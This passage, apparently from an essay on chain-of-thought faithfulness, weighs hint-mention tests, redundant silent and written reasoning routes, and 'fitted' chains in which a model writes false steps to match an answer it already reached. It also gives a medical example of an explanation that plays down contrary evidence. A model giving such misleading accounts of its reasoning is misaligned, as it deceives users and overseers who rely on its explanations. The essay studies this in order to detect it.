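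Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 chains for each question and estimated the chance that at least one chain in a group of *k* would mention the hint. With the professor hint and *k* = 16, the chance was close to 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B and below 0.5 for the other two models. With hints in the question's formatting, the chance hardly rose as *k* increased. They take the steep rise as a sign that the hint shapes the reasoning in every run but is only sometimes mentioned.

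The rise is weaker evidence than that. If each chain mentions the hint independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one mention among *k* chains is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If each chain has probability *p* of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of *k* chains mentions it always rises with *k*. For 16 chains, that chance is about 0.89 if *p* is 0.13 and about 0.03 if *p* is 0.002, so different rates of mention can produce both the steep curve and the flat one. The language model that checked for mentions was also unreliable, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. However, the results from the ellipsis and unlearning tests still held even without the chains that contained words from the hint.

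The most important passage for redundancy is in their limitations, where they describe two ways a chain might fail to mention a hint. The model may follow a single route that uses the hint and leave the hint out for lack of space. Or it may follow several routes, only one of which uses the hint, and write down a different one. Their measure can't distinguish these cases, and they say that doing so would require experiments in which researchers know which routes are active.

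In the 2026 version, Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but argue that any notable amount of it is dangerous. The two sides now differ less over the two-method chain than their papers' titles suggest, since both could agree that the written steps are real and that something important is missing. Barez and colleagues, unlike Zaman and Srivastava, make completeness part of faithfulness. How much this difference matters depends on how the omission affects the reader.

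### What happens when the two routes disagree?

People usually read an explanation to learn what the model will do next time, as well as how it reached one answer. A model might answer "Is 7 times 8 more than 50?" both by multiplying in its written reasoning and by silently forming a rough impression. Both methods give "Yes", so the written reasoning doesn't mislead the reader about that answer. But on "Is 7 times 7 more than 50?", multiplication gives 49 and so "No", while the rough impression may still give "Yes". A reader who has seen only the earlier written reasoning will expect "No".

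Let *d* be the share of new questions on which the two routes would give different answers, and *λ* the share of those on which the written route wins. A reader who expects the model to follow its written method will be right on a share

$$(1 - d) + d\lambda$$

Suppose the routes disagree on 10% of questions (*d*) and the written one wins a fifth of those (*λ*). A reader who predicts the model's answer from the written reasoning will be right on 92% of all questions but only 20% of those in dispute. Chains from questions where the routes agree reveal neither *d* nor *λ*, however many the reader examines, because a matching chain and a two-method chain look the same on those questions.

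Experiments with planted errors give some idea of *λ*. When Jia and Mu changed numbers in Gemma 2 9B's working, the error carried through to the answer far more often on harder arithmetic than on grade-school problems. This suggests that when the two routes disagree, the written one seems more likely to determine the answer on questions that are hard for the model. It seems less likely to do so on easy questions, where redundant chains are most common.

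However, a planted error comes from outside the model. In an ordinary run, the model writes the whole chain itself, and its silent leaning may influence what it writes. The false premises that Cox and colleagues produced by steering suggest that this can happen. A model that leans towards "Yes" on 7 times 7 might write that the product is 51. The reader would then see no conflict between the chain and the answer, and this fitted chain would read as smoothly as the model's sound two-method chain for 7 times 8.

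An example from Barez and colleagues shows why this could matter. A model reaches a correct diagnosis by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data, but explains it with textbook medicine. For a typical patient, both methods agree, and the explanation helps the doctor check the diagnosis. Now suppose a patient looks like the earlier cases but has a test result that points to a different disease. The doctor, who has read many sound explanations from this model, expects it to follow the test result. If the model copies the earlier diagnosis instead, it may write an explanation that plays down the result.

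*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, treats a chain of thought as faithful if the model's behaviour on changed questions matches what its reasoning implies. A researcher can test this by changing the factors that the chain presented as decisive and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly.

Changing the question tests a redundant chain only if the silent and written routes then lead to different answers. Replacing 7 times 8 with 2 times 3 should move both routes to "No", so a model would pass whichever one it followed. The two routes give different answers if the replacement is 7 times 7. To find such questions, a researcher needs some idea of the silent method, perhaps from the pattern of mistakes the model makes when it has to answer without writing.

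### Faithful about one route

One option is to call a chain faithful about one route but incomplete about the whole process. The two-method chain fits this description well, because it describes a calculation that the model did and used but omits a rough impression that would have been enough to produce the answer. This view also avoids the odd result that a chain stops being faithful once the model can answer without it.

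Without a further condition, though, the answer is too generous, because any chain that the model uses would count as faithful about the written route, including "7 times 8 is 48". It seems that the model must both use the written steps and have arrived at them in the way they suggest. The fitted chain meets only the first condition, because it presents 48 as the result of a multiplication when the model produced the number to fit an answer it had already reached.

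Judged by both conditions, the matching chain is faithful about both routes, and the two-method chain is faithful about the written one. The hesitant chain is faithful about the arithmetic but misleading about the model's confidence. The condition about origin is hard to check because it requires tracing how the model came to write a step, as Lindsey and colleagues did for Haiku's cosine. Deleting or altering the step afterwards can't show whether the condition is met.

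An incomplete chain can still do harm by leaving out a route to the answer. How much harm depends on how often the unwritten route would give a different answer, and how often that answer would then become the model's final one. In the medical example, the doctor could reasonably trust the textbook explanation as an argument for this patient's diagnosis. But to know whether to expect the same reasoning for an unusual patient, the doctor would need to see how the model handles patients whose symptoms and test results point to different diseases.
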